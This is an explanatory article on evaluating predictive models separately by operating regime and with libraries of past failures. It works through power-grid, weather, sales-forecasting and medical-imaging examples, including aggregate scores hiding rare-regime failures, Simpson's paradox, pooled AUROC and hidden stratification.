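# Testing predictive models by operating regime and on past failures

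## What are operating regimes and failure libraries?

A predictive model is any rule that uses a description of a situation to estimate something its user does not yet know, such as tomorrow's rainfall, the voltages in a power network after a line fails, or the outline of an instrument in a surgical video. People usually test such a model by running it on many cases with known answers and averaging the errors. Rare conditions add little to that average, so it can look excellent even when the model fails in the few conditions where an error does harm.

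Two testing practices address this problem. In testing by operating regime, the tester scores the model separately for each state in which the modelled system can run, such as a power grid with every line in service or with one line out. A failure library is a maintained collection of a model's serious errors, and the tester runs every later version of the model on it.

### Test sets and aggregate scores

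A model may do well on its training data simply by reproducing it, so testers set aside some cases before training, called the held-out test set, and score the model only on those. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* that one operation yields thousands of nearly identical video frames. If frames from the same patient are in both the training and test sets, a good score may reflect memorization rather than an ability to handle a new patient.

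*SureMap* (2024), a paper on estimating a model's error for many groups at once, uses ℓ(y, p(x)) for the error on one test case, where p(x) is model p's prediction for input x, y is the true answer, and ℓ is an error measure that compares the two. An aggregate score is a single figure for the whole test set, usually the mean of these errors. If ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the mean is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. If ℓ is the squared difference between prediction and truth, the mean is the mean squared error.

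### Operating regimes and slices

An operating regime is a state, or a range of conditions, in which the modelled system runs. Electricity grids provide clear examples. Grid operators rely on power-flow calculations, which work out the voltage and power at every node from the demand and the generator settings. They may need thousands of these calculations within a few minutes to check the effects of equipment failures. Engineers write N for the intact network, N-1 for the network with one component out, such as a line or a generator, and N-2 for the network with two out. *PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) contains 859,800 solved cases on six networks of 14 to 2,000 nodes, for testing machine-learning substitutes for the slow exact calculation. The cases span N, N-1 and N-2, with varied demand and generator settings. Some are close to infeasible, meaning that the grid is carrying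 as much load as it can and the equations would have no solution with any more. *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (2026) counts the normal, N-1, N-2 and close-to-infeasible cases as four "topology/operating regimes". Heavy demand is also a regime, but a less clearly defined one, because someone has to choose the level at which demand counts as heavy.

For the atmosphere, the regimes are recurring patterns of flow, each of which tends to last for an extended period before another replaces it. *Flow-dependent verification of the ECMWF ensemble over the Euro-Atlantic sector* (Ferranti, Corti and Janousek, 2014) used four of them to check the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Two are the phases of the North Atlantic Oscillation. The pressure contrast between the Azores and Iceland, and with it the westerly wind, is stronger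 than usual in the positive phase and weaker in the negative phase. The other two are Scandinavian blocking, in which a stationary high blocks the westerlies, and the Atlantic ridge, an elongated area of high pressure over the ocean. *Deep Learning Meets Teleconnections* (2025), a study of European winter forecasts, puts the positive phase at 30% of weeks, the negative phase at 19%, blocking at 24% and the ridge at 26%.

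For algorithms that outline instruments in surgical video, the operating conditions are properties of the image. Reinke and colleagues analysed 2,231 video frames, with notes on what disturbed each one. Blood appeared in 1,765 of the frames, reflections in 2,190, smoke in 702 and motion in 497, and 429 were underexposed. These counts add up to far more than 2,231 because one frame can have several of these problems at once.

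A slice is any describable subset of the test cases, whether or not it matches a state of the system. Smoky frames form a slice, and so do all the frames from one hospital. Combining descriptions quickly makes slices smaller. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the example of a medical test set with 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Other subgroups have no label. Hidden stratification occurs when a model performs very differently on unlabelled subgroups within one labelled class.

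### The overall error as a weighted sum

Suppose that the regimes do not overlap and that every test case belongs to exactly one of them. Let n be the number of test cases, nₖ the number in regime k, and Rₖ the mean error within regime k. The regime weight, wₖ = nₖ/n, is the share of cases that fall in the regime. Adding up the errors regime by regime gives the same total as adding them all at once, so the overall mean error R is

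R = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Rₖ = Σₖ wₖRₖ.

Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, start from this identity, and most reasoning about regimes rests on it. When the error in one regime changes, the overall error changes by only wₖ times as much. For a model with the same mean error in all four weather patterns above, doubling the error in the negative phase of the oscillation raises the overall error by 19%. If the error doubles instead in a state that covers one case in a thousand, the overall error rises by only 0.1%, which probably nobody notices.

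The identity fails for the surgical conditions because they overlap, so their shares sum to more than one. A tester could still split the frames into 702 with smoke and 1,529 without, which gives weights of 31% and 69%, but both groups would then include frames with blood. The identity also requires the score to be a mean of per-case errors, because an overall median or worst case is not a weighted sum of the regime values. Power mismatch is the amount by which a predicted solution fails to balance the power at a node, and Rivera and colleagues propose measuring both its mean and its maximum. The overall mean is a weighted sum of the regime means, but the overall maximum is the largest of the regime maxima, however rare its regime.

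A skill score measures how much of a reference forecast's error a model removes, with 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for no gain. Richling and colleagues show that a model's overall skill is an average of its skill in each regime, weighted by both the regime's share of cases and the reference's error in that regime relative to its overall error. In one of their synthetic examples, a model has a skill of 0.15 in the first of two 30-year periods and 0.08 in the second. Its overall skill is 0.09, below the midpoint, because the reference makes much larger errors in the second period. Halving the model's error in the first period raises its skill there from 0.15 to 0.58, but raises its overall skill only to 0.13.

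The mix of operating regimes in a test set need not match the mix in real use. Rivera and colleagues describe a scheme that draws four kinds of event with equal probability: the loss of up to two generators, up to two lines, one line and one generator, or nothing. This yields plenty of outage cases to score, but the equal shares are a design choice, not taken from any grid's records. Suppose a model errs on 1% of intact cases and 10% of outage cases. Its average error rate is 5.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but about 1.2% over a year in which outages make up 2% of the hours, even though its error rate within each regime is the same.

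A high error in one regime doesn't necessarily mean the model is defective, because some regimes are harder to predict than others. Stanski, Wilson and Burrows (1989), in *Survey of Common Verification Methods in Meteorology*, note that precipitation forecasts in Canada are usually better in winter than in summer, because summer rain varies on scales too small to predict accurately. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, note more generally that even the best possible predictor will often score differently in different groups because the groups' data differ. Comparing two models within a regime is therefore often more informative than comparing one model across regimes.

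### Misses, false alarms and calibration

An error rate treats all mistakes alike, but with dangerous events the kind of mistake matters. A miss is an event that occurred although the model had not predicted it. A false alarm is a predicted event that did not occur. A classic set of counts comes from John Finley, a sergeant who in the 1880s forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in 18 regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, reprints them:

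| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The miss rate is the share of actual events that the forecaster failed to predict, here 23/51 or 45%. The false alarm ratio is the share of predicted events that did not happen, here 72/100 or 72%. Stephenson warns against confusing it with the false alarm rate, which is the same 72 divided by all 2,752 cases without a tornado, or 2.6%. Finley counted every correct forecast, including the easy "no tornado" ones, and claimed to be right 96.6% of the time. A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time, with a miss rate of 100%.

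The overall error rate is a weighted sum. Cases with a tornado make up 1.8% of the forecasts and are wrong 45% of the time, while the other 98.2% are wrong 2.6% of the time, so 3.4% of all forecasts are wrong. But "a tornado occurred" is not an operating regime, because nobody knows it when the forecast is issued. Stanski and colleagues call a split by conditions independent of the forecast quantity, such as season or time of day, external stratification. They call a split by the forecast or observed value of the quantity itself internal stratification. Testing by regime normally uses external stratification.

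Many models return a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. *Forecast verification*, a guide by the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), calls this property reliability. A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated in every regime. Suppose a model forecasts a 30% chance of rain equally often in two regimes, and it rains on 10% of those days in one regime and 50% in the other. Across both regimes, it rains on 30% of those days, which matches the forecast.

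Probabilities also need a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probabilities. Stanski and colleagues mention that the mean probability error lacks this property. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30% and the forecaster states x. The absolute error is 1 − x if the event occurs and x if it does not, so the expected error is 0.3 + 0.4x, and the forecaster does best by stating zero. The expected squared error is 0.3(1 − x)² + 0.7x², which is smallest at x = 0.3. The Brier score is the mean of the squared errors over many forecasts.

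### Failure cases and failure libraries

A failure case is a recorded input on which a model made a serious error, along with the correct answer and the conditions at the time. For a power grid model, the record might include the network, the demand at each node, the line that was out, and the true values of the voltages that the model got badly wrong. A failure library is an organized collection of these cases, so that testers can run each new version of the model on all of them.

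Regime testing estimates how often a model fails in each state, so the test cases have to represent that state. If a model fails on 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen N-1 cases, 2% is a fair estimate of its failure rate in N-1. A failure library checks whether known failures return. Its cases are included because an earlier version failed on them, so if a new version fails on 2 of 40, the tester learns which old errors are present but can't infer a 5% failure rate in any regime.

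A failure rate cannot replace the library either. The 2% figure would not show whether the error behind last winter's near-blackout has come back, because that case may not be in the sample, and if it is, it is only one case in a thousand. Two versions can also fail equally often but on different cases. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. However many negative flips there are, the failure rate stays the same if the new version corrects an equal number of old errors.

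### Where the two practices came from

Finley's tornado forecasts are also part of the history of regime testing, or at least of the dissatisfaction that led to it. Within six months of his 1884 article, three papers had criticized his scoring or proposed another measure, according to Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996). Meteorologists later began to score forecasts separately by season, region and weather situation, which Richling and colleagues call conditional verification. The earliest work they cite on flow patterns and forecast quality is by Grønås, from 1982. By 1989 Stanski and colleagues were complaining that weather services had "oversold" summary scores, which couldn't show forecasters how well a method did in one weather situation compared with another. JWGFVR similarly warns that pooling all cases can bias the results toward the regime with the most samples, such as days with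 no severe weather.

Failure libraries come from software engineering. Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work. To guard against regressions, they commonly write a small test for each bug they fix and run all the tests after every change. A failure library applies the same practice to a model's predictions, but a new training run can change a model's behaviour everywhere at once, whereas a programmer usually edits one part of a program.

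In machine learning, separate scoring developed largely around questions of fairness. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, use the term disaggregated evaluation for assessing a system and reporting its performance separately for different groups of people. The arithmetic is the same when the groups are states of a grid or an atmosphere. Barocas and colleagues describe the idea as conceptually simple, but say that designing an evaluation involves many choices, some of which affect the results and therefore the conclusions drawn from them.

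## How can a model with high overall accuracy fail in one operating regime?

Rare regimes have little weight in an aggregate score, so a model that often fails in one can outscore a model that is safer to use.

### An example from a power grid

Suppose two models predict, hour by hour, whether any line on a grid will overload. A tester scores both on the same 10,000 hours, of which 9,500 are normal, 400 have heavy loads and 100 have a line out of service. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

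| Regime | Hours | Error rate of A | Errors of A | Error rate of B | Errors of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9,500 | 1% | 95 | 2% | 190 |
| Heavy load | 400 | 5% | 20 | 4% | 16 |
| Line outage | 100 | 40% | 40 | 10% | 10 |
| All hours | 10,000 | 1.55% | 155 | 2.16% | 216 |

Model A is more accurate overall than model B (98.45% versus 97.84%), but it is wrong four times as often during outages. A makes 95 fewer errors than B in normal hours, which outweighs its 30 extra errors in outages and 4 extra errors under heavy load. Anyone who compares only overall accuracy will therefore choose A.

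The ranking depends on the mix of hours. If heavy load stays at 4% of hours and outages make up a share w, the overall error rate is 1.16% + 0.39w for A and 2.08% + 0.08w for B. These are equal when w is about 3%. In a stormy period with outages in 10% of hours and normal operation in 86%, A's accuracy drops to about 94.9% and B's only to about 97.1%, so the ranking reverses although neither model has changed. *Beyond Model Ranking* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of sales forecasts, proves the general rule that a fixed model's expected error changes linearly with the share of difficult cases. The slope is the model's error on difficult cases minus its error on ordinary ones. The rule does not cover a model retrained on the new mix.

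The ranking can also reverse if some errors do more harm than others. On the original 10,000 hours, B is the better choice once an error during an outage does slightly more than three times as much harm as an error at any other time.

### Models scored on different test sets

In the example above, testers scored both models on the same hours, and A really was better in normal operation. A stranger result is possible when testers score two models on different mixes of regimes. Suppose one team tests model C on a set with many outages, and another tests model D on a set with few.

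| Regime | Errors of C | Errors of D |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 5 of 500 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Line outage | 50 of 500 (10%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| All cases | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) | 33 of 1,000 (3.3%) |

Model C is better in both regimes but looks worse overall because half of its test cases were outages. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Simpson, though Richling and colleagues cite papers on it from 1899 and 1903.

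The remedy is to score both models on the same cases or, if that is impossible, to weight their error rates in each regime by the same mix. With D's mix of 90% intact and 10% outage cases, C's error rate would be 1.9%, compared with 3.3% for D. If the score is a mean of per-case errors and both models use the same regime weights, a model that is better in every regime must also be better overall. This isn't true of every score, and AUROC, discussed below, is an exception.

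### Opposite biases that cancel

Positive and negative errors can cancel each other in an average. If a demand forecast is 100 megawatts too high in normal hours and 100 megawatts too low in an equal number of heavy-load hours, its mean error is zero even though it is wrong every hour. Its mean absolute error is 100 megawatts, which shows that the forecast is wrong but not that it is too low when the grid has the least capacity to spare.

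Nie and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com found that biases in real forecasts almost completely cancelled out. They used 31,213 series of daily product sales, each 89 days long, and grouped them by three properties: frequent days with no sales, a skewed distribution, and high variability, meaning a standard deviation of at least 1.5 times the mean. A series could have more than one property. Series with none formed a fourth group, called benign. The bias in each group is the total forecast minus total sales, divided by total sales.

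A Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network trained to minimize the mean squared error, had an overall bias of only −0.4% in its sales forecasts. It overestimated sales of benign products by 1.5%, but underestimated sales of products with frequent zero-sales days by 8% and of highly variable products by 33%. Products with irregular sales tend to sell in small volumes, so a slight overestimate elsewhere can offset a large relative underestimate for them.

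Nie and colleagues measure how uneven the bias is by taking the difference between each group's bias and the overall bias, squaring the four differences, adding them and taking the square root. This network scores 0.338, while a model with the same bias in every group would score zero. A model can score well on this measure and still be inaccurate. A simple rule based on recent sales scored only 0.027 but had a larger total absolute error than any of the trained models in the comparison.

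### Training on a pooled loss

Averaging over regimes can cause a failure as well as hide one. Training usually adjusts a model's parameters to minimize the average loss, the error measure used for training. Common regimes therefore have the most influence on the parameters, as they do on an aggregate test score.

Suppose, for example, that the true value is 10 in 95% of cases and 30 in the other 5%, and the model can only predict a single constant. The constant with the smallest mean squared error is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 11, which is off by 1 in the common regime and by 19 in the rare one. A model that could recognize the rare regime and had enough data from it could learn both values, but whether real models do so has to be tested.

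Nie and colleagues tested it by training XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, in three ways: a single model on all the series, separate models for the different sales patterns, and separate models for random groups that matched the pattern groups in number and size. The random groups show whether any gain comes from the patterns themselves or just from dividing the data. In the table, uneven bias is the measure described above, and total absolute error is a share of total sales.

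| Training loss | Measure | One pooled model | Random groups | Pattern groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Uneven bias | 0.243 | 0.260 | 0.041 |
| | Total absolute error | 46.8% | 46.8% | 46.2% |
| Tweedie | Uneven bias | 0.163 | 0.151 | 0.014 |
| | Total absolute error | 45.9% | 46.1% | 45.4% |
| Absolute error | Uneven bias | 0.675 | 0.658 | 0.899 |
| | Total absolute error | 42.7% | 43.2% | 42.6% |

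Separate training removed most of the uneven bias with both squared error and the Tweedie loss, which suits data with many zeros and a few large values. Training on random groups had little effect, so the gain must come from the sales patterns. With squared error, the uneven bias fell by 83% but the total absolute error fell by only 1.3%, so a tester who looked only at the total would have seen almost no reason to prefer the separate models.

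The result for absolute error has a different cause. Forecasting the median minimizes absolute error, while forecasting the mean minimizes squared error. If a product sells nothing on 90% of days and 100 units on the other 10%, its mean is 10 and its median is zero, so a model trained on absolute error minimizes its loss by forecasting no sales. Pooling partly masks this tendency, so separate training made the bias worse. The pooled model already underestimated sales of highly variable products by 69%, although it had the lowest total absolute error of the three pooled models in the table.

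The evidence for separate training is weaker for the neural network. Separate training reduced its uneven bias from 0.335 to 0.140 with squared error, but increased it slightly, from 0.873 to 0.881, with the Tweedie loss. For shallow trees, enlarging the pooled model helped only in part. With 32 times as many trees, its uneven bias fell from 0.837 to 0.120, still well above the 0.041 of the separate models.

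### Why pooled AUROC is not an average over regimes

Many models return a risk score, and testers often judge how well the scores rank the cases. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of events that the model flags against the share of non-events that it flags, at every possible alarm threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counted as half. The area is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

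The two cases in such a comparison can come from different regimes. For two regimes there are four kinds of pair, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes the pooled AUROC as a sum over them. In slightly different notation, it is

AUROC = p₁q₁A₁₁ + p₂q₂A₂₂ + p₁q₂A₁₂ + p₂q₁A₂₁

Here pᵢ is the share of all events that fall in regime i, qⱼ is the share of all non-events that fall in regime j, and Aᵢⱼ is the probability that an event from regime i outranks a non-event from regime j. A₁₁ and A₂₂ are the AUROCs within the two regimes. A₁₂ and A₂₁ compare cases across regimes, so no test within a single regime measures them. Kallus and Zhou named this type of quantity xAUC in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019).

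A model can therefore have a good pooled AUROC just by distinguishing the regimes. Suppose that 18 of 900 intact hours and 30 of 100 outage hours have an overload, and that a model's score shows only whether a line is out. Within each regime all its scores are tied, so it can't distinguish dangerous hours from safe ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. The pooled AUROC compares every overload hour with every safe hour. In 58% of these pairs, the overload hour is an outage hour and the safe hour is intact, so the model ranks them correctly. Another 39% are ties and 3% are in the wrong order, which gives a pooled AUROC of 0.78.

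*A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) calculates the same effect for five collections of speech recordings from 590 speakers. The share of speakers with depression ranges from 11% to 52% across the collections. A predictor given only the speaker's collection has a pooled AUROC of 0.697. Classifiers built on six representations of the speech had pooled AUROCs between 0.629 and 0.725, but they scored between 0.434 and 0.475 when trained on four collections and tested on the fifth.

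Part of that drop could come from the new languages and recording conditions in the fifth collection. To isolate the effect of the different depression rates, Polak and colleagues removed speakers until the rate was 19% in every collection. For one representation, WavLM-Base, the gap between the two kinds of test shrank from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing a similar number of speakers without changing the rates left the gap almost unchanged, so the smaller sample doesn't explain why it shrank.

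Combining datasets can also understate a model's performance. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulated two datasets in which the model's scores ran higher in one than in the other. The combined AUROC was too high when the dataset with higher scores also had more cancers, and could be too low when it had fewer.

A model can have a higher AUROC than its rival in every regime but a lower one when the regimes are pooled, even with both models scored on the same cases. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct such a case with three regimes, each with as many events as non-events. One model gives non-events and events scores of 4 and 5 in the first regime, 8 and 9 in the second, and 12 and 13 in the third. Its AUROC is 1 within each regime, but it ranks every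 event in the first regime below every non-event in the second. In an equal mix of all three regimes, its AUROC is only 0.67, lower than that of a rival with an AUROC of 0.71 in every regime and every mix. Testing every pair of regimes would not have revealed the problem, because the first model has an AUROC of at least 0.75 on any mix of two.

To see whether this happens in practice, Movahhedrad and colleagues tested 35 methods for estimating how likely a language model's answers are to be wrong. They compared all 595 pairs of methods on 11,019 answers from four question-answering tasks. On the half of the data reserved for confirmation, one method won in all four tasks but lost under some mixture of them in 66 comparisons. These reversals disappeared when they replaced the scores with ranks within each task, which makes the scores comparable across tasks. They also compared confidence scores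 for an image classifier, with four families of image corruption as the groups. There, 15 comparisons had the same winner in every family, but none reversed under any mixture.

Whether pooled AUROC is the right measure depends on how people will use the scores. If an operator ranks all hours of the year by risk, a model that places outage hours above normal ones is useful. But an operator who already knows that a line is out needs to know which outage hours are dangerous, and only the AUROC within outages is relevant to that.

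### Why overall skill depends on the reference forecast

An overall skill score also depends on how well the reference forecast does in each regime. If R is the model's mean error, R′ the reference's mean error, and a perfect forecast has zero error, the skill is S = 1 − R/R′. Let Rₖ and R′ₖ be the two errors in regime k, Sₖ = 1 − Rₖ/R′ₖ the skill there, and wₖ the regime weight. Since both overall errors are weighted sums of the regime errors,

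S = (R′ − R)/R′ = Σₖ wₖ(R′ₖ − Rₖ)/R′ = Σₖ wₖ (R′ₖ/R′) Sₖ

The last step multiplies and divides each term by R′ₖ. Richling and colleagues call R′ₖ/R′ the reference weighting. A regime where the reference does well has little influence on the overall skill, even if the regime is common and the model does badly there. In their synthetic example with two 30-year periods, the product of the two weights is about 0.09 for the first period and 0.91 for the second, so halving the model's error in the first period barely raised the overall skill.

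They found a similar imbalance in real climate forecasts. They compared a high-resolution system for predicting temperatures two to five years ahead with its low-resolution predecessor, the reference, over the North Atlantic west of Europe. The overall skill was about zero, so the two systems looked equally accurate. They then split the forecasts by the state of the Atlantic when each forecast began. The newer system was better when the ocean's long-term temperature cycle was near its average, but worse in the warm phase, with a skill of −0.55, and in the cool phase, with −0.2. The older system had been unusually accurate in the warm phase, so the reference weighting there was only 0.5, compared with 0.9 in the cool phase. Both phases therefore reduced the overall skill by similar amounts, which made the much larger loss in the warm phase hard to see.

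A model that only distinguishes between regimes can also get a high skill score if the reference forecast ignores the regime, much as it can get a high pooled AUROC. Suppose the average temperature is 0°C in winter and 20°C in summer, with a standard deviation of 3°C in each season. A forecaster who always states the seasonal average has a mean squared error of 9. Always stating the annual average of 10°C gives an error of 109, so the forecaster's skill is 0.92 against the annual average but zero against the seasonal average. Richling and colleagues warn of this kind of misreading when the reference climatology differs between subsets.

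### Chest drains and hidden stratification

In all these examples, the tester knows which regime each case belongs to. In practice, often nobody has recorded the regime. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues named this problem "hidden stratification" in their 2019 paper *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, which appeared at the ACM Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning in 2020.

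Their best-known example concerns pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The researchers used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. The labels include pneumothorax but not chest drains. The researchers tested an existing reproduction of CheXNet, a widely cited neural network for classifying chest X-rays.

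A radiologist looking through the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. One of the researchers, also a radiologist, then labelled the test images for drains. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time with a drain and 60% without.

About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually harmless, so the network was least reliable for the patients who most needed a diagnosis. If all three AUROCs used the same comparison images without pneumothorax, the 80% share would give an overall value of 0.91 instead of 0.87. The subgroup figures must therefore rest on different comparison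 images or a different count of cases, and they don't show each group's exact contribution to the total.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subgroups. In one, schema completion, experts list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly. The researchers did this for a hip-fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994. The detector found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of those in the femoral neck, one part of the bone, and 90.0% of subtle ones. There were only 38 images of subtle fractures, and the detector missed about four. The researchers also labelled subgroups in MURA, a set of limb X-rays marked only as normal or abnormal. The AUROC there was 0.91 overall, but 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Schema completion takes a lot of expert time and can't find subgroups that the experts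 didn't list.

In error auditing, the method that uncovered the drains, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern and then labels only the features that seem suspicious. This takes less work, but the expert has to recognize the pattern, which is difficult if a dangerous subgroup has only a few images.

The remaining method uses an algorithm to cluster the images by the network's internal representation of them, then compares the clusters' error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster, so a reviewer would have had a strong clue that the errors were linked to drains. On MURA, the clusters hardly differed in their share of implants or joint disease. Researchers have since developed many other automatic search methods.

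### What researchers have found since

Later tests found the same weakness on other images and in newer models. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, CheXNet did poorly on pneumothoraces of any size without a tube, and improved as the share of cases with tubes rose.

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images for use in many tasks. With a simple classifier added, the models had overall AUROCs for pneumothorax between 0.870 and 0.964. To limit the effect of size differences on the result, the researchers then looked only at the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces. Two models detected about 96% of these when a chest tube was visible, but all eight did no better than guessing when there was no tube. Further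 training of the whole network raised the best model's detection rate without a tube to 72%.

Li and colleagues also asked the models to outline the pneumothorax. The outlines were poor for small cases even when a tube was present, although most of the models had classified those images correctly. This suggests that the models had learned to recognize the tube rather than the air. In the data, 77% of small pneumothoraces (457 of 595) had a tube, compared with 11% of images without a pneumothorax, so the tube was a useful clue during training.

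Such a clue can also make one problem look like another. The 2024 study *Slicing Through Bias* investigated why pneumothorax detectors perform differently for men and women. It found a clear difference on CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays, in which the share of images with drains differs between the sexes. When the researchers balanced the data by drain, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the drains caused a large part of the gap. A tester who split the results only by sex would have found a real gap but missed this cause.

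Features other than drains also matter. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, the software found 61% of pneumothoraces on X-rays of patients lying on their backs. It detected 97% of the large ones but only 45% of those measuring 35 millimetres or less. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that a mammography model was more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after accounting for breast density, race and age.

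The labels needed to check for such failures are often missing. CheXpert doesn't come with drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a separate network to detect drains. That network had an AUROC of 0.84 on a test set of 60 images, and the researchers kept only the X-rays on which it was most confident. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always match the information developers have about their images. Scores by age, sex or hospital can look acceptable while a model fails in a condition that nobody recorded.

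## How are regimes drawn, and what has testing by regime shown?

Testers who score a model separately in each regime have set the boundaries by the physical state of the system, the load on it, the quality of the model's input, and location. In driving and aviation, engineers often write down the operating conditions before they have any data.

### Physical state

The High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR) is a weather model with grid points 3 kilometres apart that U.S. forecasters use in daily operations. *On the Importance of Regime-Specific Evaluations for Numerical Weather Prediction Models* (2024) compares its output with measurements from the U.S. Climate Reference Network for all of 2021. The researchers grouped days by how fast the air near the ground warmed, how much sunlight reached the ground, and how moist the soil was at a depth of 5 centimetres, then calculated the bias (forecast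 minus measurement) for each group.

| Kind of day | Temperature bias | Sunlight bias |
|---|---|---|
| Slow warming | about +2°C | up to 170 W/m² |
| Fast warming | about −1°C | up to 100 W/m² |
| Little sunlight | about +3°C | up to 190 W/m² |
| Strong sunlight | about −2.5°C | up to 80 W/m² |

The first two rows cover afternoons and the last two cover the daytime. Averaged over equal numbers of dull and sunny days, the temperature bias would be only about +0.25°C, because the errors cancel as they do in the sales forecasts above. Soil moisture made little difference to either bias, but the model's soil was too wet in dry conditions and too dry in wet ones.

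Results like these help developers find the cause of an error. On dull days the model had far too much sunlight at the ground, which suggests too little cloud and would also explain why the air was too warm. On sunny days the model also had too much sunlight, but its air was too cold. The cold must have another cause, perhaps the way the model divides the sun's energy between warming the air and evaporating water.

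However, the researchers grouped the days by measured values, an example of the internal stratification described earlier, and this grouping by itself produces part of the pattern. Any imperfect forecast tends to be too high on the days with the lowest measurements and too low on those with the highest, as the soil moisture forecasts were.

### Stress level

Besides power flow, grid operators solve a harder problem called optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without breaking any limit on voltages, generators or lines. Three 2026 papers tested neural networks on one or the other of these problems under stress, and their results seem at first to disagree.

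Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, trained eight designs of graph neural network, which passes information along a network's connections, on solved optimal power flow problems. Error rose with total load for every design, sharply for three that treat all parts of the grid alike and less for transformers and designs with separate rules for generators, loads and nodes. Errors also tended to be larger at nodes with more connections (correlation 0.51). Li and colleagues recommend reporting the 95th and 99th percentiles of violations in each operating regime as well as the mean, because a few large violations can make a model unusable.

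Total load did not vary much in this test. The cases came from OPFData, a public collection. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that each load in it was multiplied independently by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Independent changes largely cancel across a grid, so the total on a network with 99 equal loads would have a standard deviation of just over 1%, and somewhat more if the loads were unequal. The high-load cases were therefore probably only a few percent above normal, but errors still grew.

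Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, made much larger changes. They trained a range of methods on a 118-node network under typical conditions, then tested them without retraining in two other scenarios. The first kept the same operating limits but roughly doubled the spread of the loads, from a relative standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.25. Errors and violations typically doubled with the full equations and tripled with a simplified linear version. The second scenario used heavier loads and different operating limits. A plain neural network's error in predicting generator output rose from 0.3% of the average output to 87%.

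This second figure reflects both heavier loads and changed limits. The plain network receives only the demand at each node, so it returns the same answer for two cases with the same demand but different limits, even though the correct answers may differ. To separate the two effects, a tester would need one scenario with heavier loads and the old limits, and another with the old loads and new limits.

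Some of the methods were trained with penalties for breaking the physical limits, but under the new conditions their violations were as large as those of the plain neural network. Only two methods kept violations low, and both run a conventional optimization with the new limits after the neural network makes its prediction. One of them checks the prediction and solves the whole problem again if the check fails, which happened in every case in the tests under typical conditions. This method took 564 milliseconds per case on the 118-node network, compared with 11 for the plain neural network. Its robustness therefore comes mainly from the conventional solver.

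Puech and colleagues report a much more favourable result for GENCO, a neural network tested on ordinary power flow. They trained it on 140,000 cases from a 2,000-node Texas network with up to two components out of service. The generator settings came from before the outages, so power sometimes shifted onto lines that could not safely carry it. Only 1,979 of about 28 million line readings (0.0071%) were overloads. Even so, for lines loaded to between 100% and 110% of their thermal limit, the model's mean error was only 0.4% of that limit. Puech and colleagues conclude that developers can predict overloads accurately without adding extra overload cases to the training data. Because the researchers grouped the lines by true loading, the 0.4% error doesn't measure how often the model predicts an overload on a line that has none.

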